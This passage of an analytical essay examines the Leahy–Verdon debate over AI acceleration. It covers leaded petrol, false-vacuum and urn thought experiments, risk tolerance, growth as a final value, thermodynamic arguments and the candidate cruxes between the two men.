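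Leahy explained afterwards why he asks such questions. He might ask, for example, whether an opponent would agree not to open-source human-level AI if it were dangerous. If the opponent refuses even then, arguing about whether it is dangerous is pointless, because the answer wouldn't change his policy. If he agrees, the danger is a crux and worth debating. Leahy admitted that the method fails when somebody takes 20 minutes to answer a yes-or-no question.

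The method is sensible, and it worked here, since Verdon gave up the principle that no technology deserves a ban. The obvious next question was whether any kind of AI deserves one, but Leahy went on to more analogies instead.

In an online discussion on 4 February 2024, the day after the episode came out, Verdon said that research meant to protect people from viruses had created COVID by accident (transcript in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, 2024). He argued that a free market would never look for such viruses, because nearly everything it could find would be harmful. Scientists still dispute where COVID came from, but if Verdon is right about the research, it sounds like something to ban. He took it mainly as a reason to distrust experts who ask for a monopoly on dangerous AI research. He can therefore accept Leahy's principle and still oppose the people most likely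 to apply it.

### Leaded petrol and the collapse of the vacuum

They then discussed leaded petrol for about eight minutes. The viewer's notes skip this, and the chapter title doesn't identify who raised it, but the example is awkward for Verdon whoever chose it. In the 1920s General Motors, Du Pont and Standard Oil of New Jersey began adding lead, a known poison, to petrol because it made engines run better. Drivers got the benefit while everybody breathed the lead, so a company that left it out gained little. Competition failed to remove it for half a century, and governments started to phase it out in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

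The harm from lead was repairable in the sense that civilisation survived to correct it, though many of the victims never recovered. If a product does damage *h* a year, and people need *d* years to notice and *b* years to ban it, the total damage is *h*(*d* + *b*). For lead the total was enormous but finite, and acting sooner at any point would have reduced it. Many harms from AI could follow the same pattern, such as a chatbot giving teenagers bad medical advice. In such cases, waiting for evidence allows more damage but is not absurd.

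Leahy's next example was a harm nobody could correct. Empty space may be in a "false vacuum", a state stable against small disturbances but without the lowest possible energy, like a ball resting in a dip halfway up a hill. If one spot fell to a lower-energy state, a bubble would spread from it at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Leahy asked what people should do if someone invented a device that could set this off, and whether they should hide it. The question tests Verdon's support for open source, because hardly anyone would want the plans published. The notes don't record a direct answer, only that Verdon replied with his own scenario about aliens. In the formula for lead, *d* and *b* no longer mean anything, since nobody would be left to notice the damage or pass a law.

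The viewer begged the two men to get to the actual topic. A commenter replied that this was it, and compared the device to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which inventors draw balls from an urn. Most balls are harmless or useful, but a black one destroys the civilisation that draws it. Leahy's remarks support the commenter. According to a machine transcript quoted in the comments, he said that AI is only the most pressing example of what he cares about, "the stewardship of technology", and that he would have worried about nuclear weapons had he been born 50 years earlier. He added that the world had twice come close to nuclear war during the Cold War, with a single person preventing it.

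Another commenter answered that no black ball has turned up so far, and that anyone who believes in one should prove it exists. But a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If each major invention had a 3 per cent chance of ending civilisation, civilisation would still have a 5 per cent chance of surviving a hundred of them, so a hundred safe inventions can't comfortably rule out a risk that high. The record is also biased, because only civilisations that have survived can look back at one.

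None of this shows that AI is a black ball. The viewer complained that Leahy assumed it was and then argued that nobody should build something that kills everyone, which Verdon had never denied. That criticism is fair, because the vacuum device has one effect and no benefits, while AI has many uses and nobody knows how likely the worst outcome is. The thought experiment shows that some harm is final and that trial and error is useless against it, but Leahy still needed his premises about alignment to put AI in the same class.

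### Dangerous aliens and tolerance for risk

Verdon offered the counter-example of a universe containing dangerous aliens, which he and Leahy discussed for two minutes. He presumably wanted Leahy to admit that restraint can leave a civilisation defenceless, as in his later story of the two Earths and the asteroid.

The closest parallel is a rival state that keeps building AI after others stop. But the aliens would be dangerous whatever people on Earth did, while racing to build AI helps create the danger Leahy fears.

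The conversation then turned to how much risk each man would accept. Verdon put his view most clearly the next day. He said that nobody can show a machine has no chance of doing something terrible, so a rule to shut it down until people know it's safe would mean shutting it down for good, because "you'll never know". This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty, but it doesn't rule out setting a limit on risk that is above zero. Aviation regulators, for instance, ask a manufacturer to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, about one in a billion per hour of flight, rather than to prove that an aircraft can't crash.

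Engineers can estimate such a figure because they understand the parts of an aircraft and have records of earlier crashes. Nobody has a comparable method for estimating the chance of losing control of AI. With about eight billion people alive, a one in a million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a 1 per cent chance to 80 million. Two people with the same tolerance for risk could therefore reach opposite conclusions about AI from different estimates. Unlike a founder who stakes his own company, most of the people at risk from AI have not agreed to the gamble.

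### Growth and value

About 50 minutes in, Leahy argued that someone who cares about growth can't care about anything else. The viewer thought this was a trick that would work against any goal. By that logic, someone who loves puppies would care only about puppies and let everyone starve because they were too busy cuddling them to grow food, and someone who wants to stop AI would welcome human extinction because it would stop AI.

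A commenter answered that the argument applies only to final values, things a person wants for their own sake. Leahy wants to stop AI so that people survive, and extinction would defeat that purpose. If growth is itself the purpose, there is no further goal to limit it.

A lot depends on whether growth is Verdon's final value. In the discussion on 4 February he measured progress by "the scope and scale of civilization". He also said that an adaptable economy settles on the cultures and technologies that benefit people most and produce the most growth, as if the two always went together. Mowshowitz noted that Verdon briefly conceded during the debate that free energy and growth were not his only final values, and accused him of often switching between a modest claim and a far stronger one. Both debaters complained of "bait and switch".

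The concession lets Verdon answer Leahy's extreme cases, but it makes growth one value among several. He then has to explain how much growth he would give up for the others, including human survival, and "accelerate" is no longer a sufficient answer.

The measure itself shows why this is important. The astronomer Carl Sagan turned the Kardashev scale into a formula,

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10,

where *P* is the power a civilisation uses, in watts. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, which gives a score of about 0.73. The formula contains no term for people. A planet of automated factories using the same power would also score 0.73, even if nobody lived there. The commenter called this kind of problem Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good guide once people make it their target.

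### What physics favours and what is good

Verdon bases his case for growth on thermodynamics. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (December 2023), he said that living things maintain themselves "by acquiring free energy and consuming it". The e/acc claim is that nature favours whatever does this well, so matter tends towards life, then intelligence, then larger civilisations. As Jezos he gave the idea a religious flavour, boasting of building a conduit for "the thermodynamic god that created us", as quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

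The result he cites is the Crooks fluctuation theorem:

*P*<sub>F</sub>(*W*) / *P*<sub>R</sub>(−*W*) = exp[(*W* − Δ*F*) / *kT*].

Suppose someone pushes a microscopic system from one state to another. *P*<sub>F</sub>(*W*) is the probability that this takes an amount of work *W*, and *P*<sub>R</sub>(−*W*) is the probability of getting the same work back by running the process in reverse. Δ*F* is the difference in free energy between the two states, *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The work lost as heat is *W* − Δ*F*. If the loss is 10*kT*, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

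The theorem explains why processes that give off a lot of heat are hard to undo. But it compares a process only with its own reverse and doesn't rank possible futures. Burning a barrel of petrol would release a lot of heat, yet the barrel can sit in a shed for years. Deriving a law that favours intelligence from the theorem requires further assumptions about which processes start and which structures last.

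Even if there were such a law, it wouldn't make growth good. The argument would also need the premise that whatever nature favours is good, and Verdon has reason to reject it. Thermodynamics also leads towards heat death, and he recalled in the conversation transcribed by diyhpl.us that this prospect had helped push him towards nihilism. If he doesn't have to welcome heat death just because physics favours it, other people don't have to welcome growth for that reason either.

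This is the gap between "is" and "ought", which Leahy raised many times. By the viewer's account, Leahy said he valued friendship, and Verdon replied that evolution had built this into humans. Leahy said Verdon was confusing "is" with "ought". The viewer disagreed with Leahy, and a commenter sided with him. Verdon's remark explains where the value came from, but it doesn't justify ranking growth above friendship. People like sweet food because sugar gave their ancestors energy, but it doesn't follow that they should care only about calories.

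About an hour after the false vacuum first came up, Verdon said e/acc aimed to maximise free energy, and Leahy asked whether e/acc should then aim to collapse the vacuum. The viewer called this bad faith. Another reader defended the question, despite thinking Leahy had debated badly. The reader argued that people who say they value something normally allow for exceptions, but that Verdon bases his goal on physics, and the exponent in the Crooks theorem has no term for such exceptions.

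The reader is right that Verdon invited the question, but two other comments suggest a good answer he could have given. One said he should have spoken of maximising the rate at which free energy is used up. The other pointed out that free energy is energy available for work, and asked how anyone could harness what a collapsing vacuum released. The collapse seems to achieve the goal of using up free energy, but it defeats the goal of having a civilisation put energy to work, because no civilisation remains. Choosing the second goal means caring about who uses the energy and what for, and that choice can't be derived from physics.

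### Whether people have to survive

Leahy's question about the vacuum also touched on whether Verdon would mind if humanity disappeared. In the movement's manifesto, quoted in comments on Mowshowitz's *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023), Verdon and his allies write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". A substrate is the material a mind runs on, such as brain cells or silicon. They add that intelligence must move to other materials to spread to the stars.

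Mowshowitz concluded that Verdon supported actions he thought likely to kill everyone, and that he would call the result good. Mowshowitz estimated that only about 15 per cent of people who use the e/acc label agree with Verdon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist about AI, thought he and Verdon disagreed about whether the outcome would be terrible, and doubted that they disagreed about what it would be.

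Some commenters thought this misread Verdon. One passed on a friend's view that Verdon doesn't expect AI to kill people, because he trusts markets to keep AI useful to them and thinks a world with less consciousness would be worse. On this reading, he could find consolation in machines outliving humanity after an asteroid strike without wanting the strike to happen.

Someone can accept the manifesto's claim about substrate, that a mind made of silicon would matter as much as a human one, and still think it monstrous to kill eight billion people to make room for it. Most people think the French and the Japanese matter equally, and would not accept replacing one with the other. But the claim does imply that human extinction need not be the end of everything valuable. How bad extinction would be then depends partly on what came afterwards, and a person who believes this may accept more risk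 than Leahy would.

It also matters whether the successors would be conscious. The manifesto tells readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning capable machines that feel nothing, because conscious ones will outcompete them. A commenter asked for evidence for this claim and noted that the opposite view lacks evidence too. If the manifesto is wrong, the most competitive future could involve vast energy use but no conscious beings.

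### How listeners took it, and the candidate cruxes

The debate changed few minds among the people who discussed it on LessWrong. The viewer saw "tribal posturing" from both men and came away more sceptical of Leahy. Leahy's main defender there thought Leahy was right about everything and Verdon was evasive, but was uncomfortable with one thought experiment that people could take as a veiled death threat. A third reader thought Verdon had won with poor arguments because he was better at hostile debate, and wanted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to take Leahy's place.

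They also disagreed about the root of the dispute. Yudkowsky's suggestion that it is about values can't be the whole explanation. If Verdon decided that human survival mattered more than anything, he could still oppose limits on AI, because he thinks concentrated power is the greater danger. He would find it much harder to oppose them if he came to believe that ordinary development was likely to produce AI nobody could correct. Leahy would lose most of his case if alignment proved easy, although he would still worry about misuse.

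The day after the episode, Verdon argued that alignment is manageable. Companies, he said, are already smarter than any individual, and people control them through trade and competition. In AlphaGrowth's transcript, he remarks that he couldn't design an Apple headset alone. But companies consist of people, who can quit, testify or go to prison, and a company that killed its customers would go out of business. An AI system might not depend on people in these ways. Leaded petrol is also a problem for the comparison, because three of America's largest companies put it on the market and governments had to get rid of it.

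In the same discussion, Verdon asked who would keep a central authority in check and said that his opponents never have an answer. Leahy had told him that existing institutions couldn't handle very powerful technology, so the two start from a similar distrust.

| Candidate crux | Leahy | Verdon | In the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could people repair the worst failure of AI? | No, it could be final | Probably, since they can adapt as problems appear | Identified through the vacuum device and the dice, but hardly argued for AI itself |
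| Does human survival matter for its own sake? | Yes | Growth isn't his only final value, but minds need not be biological | Touched |
| Can anyone enforce limits without tyranny? | Yes, with better institutions and cooperation between countries | No, because nobody could check the enforcer | Touched, in the long discussion of institutions |
| Is alignment hard? | Yes, nobody knows how to control systems smarter than people | Less than pessimists think, since markets already align companies | Largely missed |
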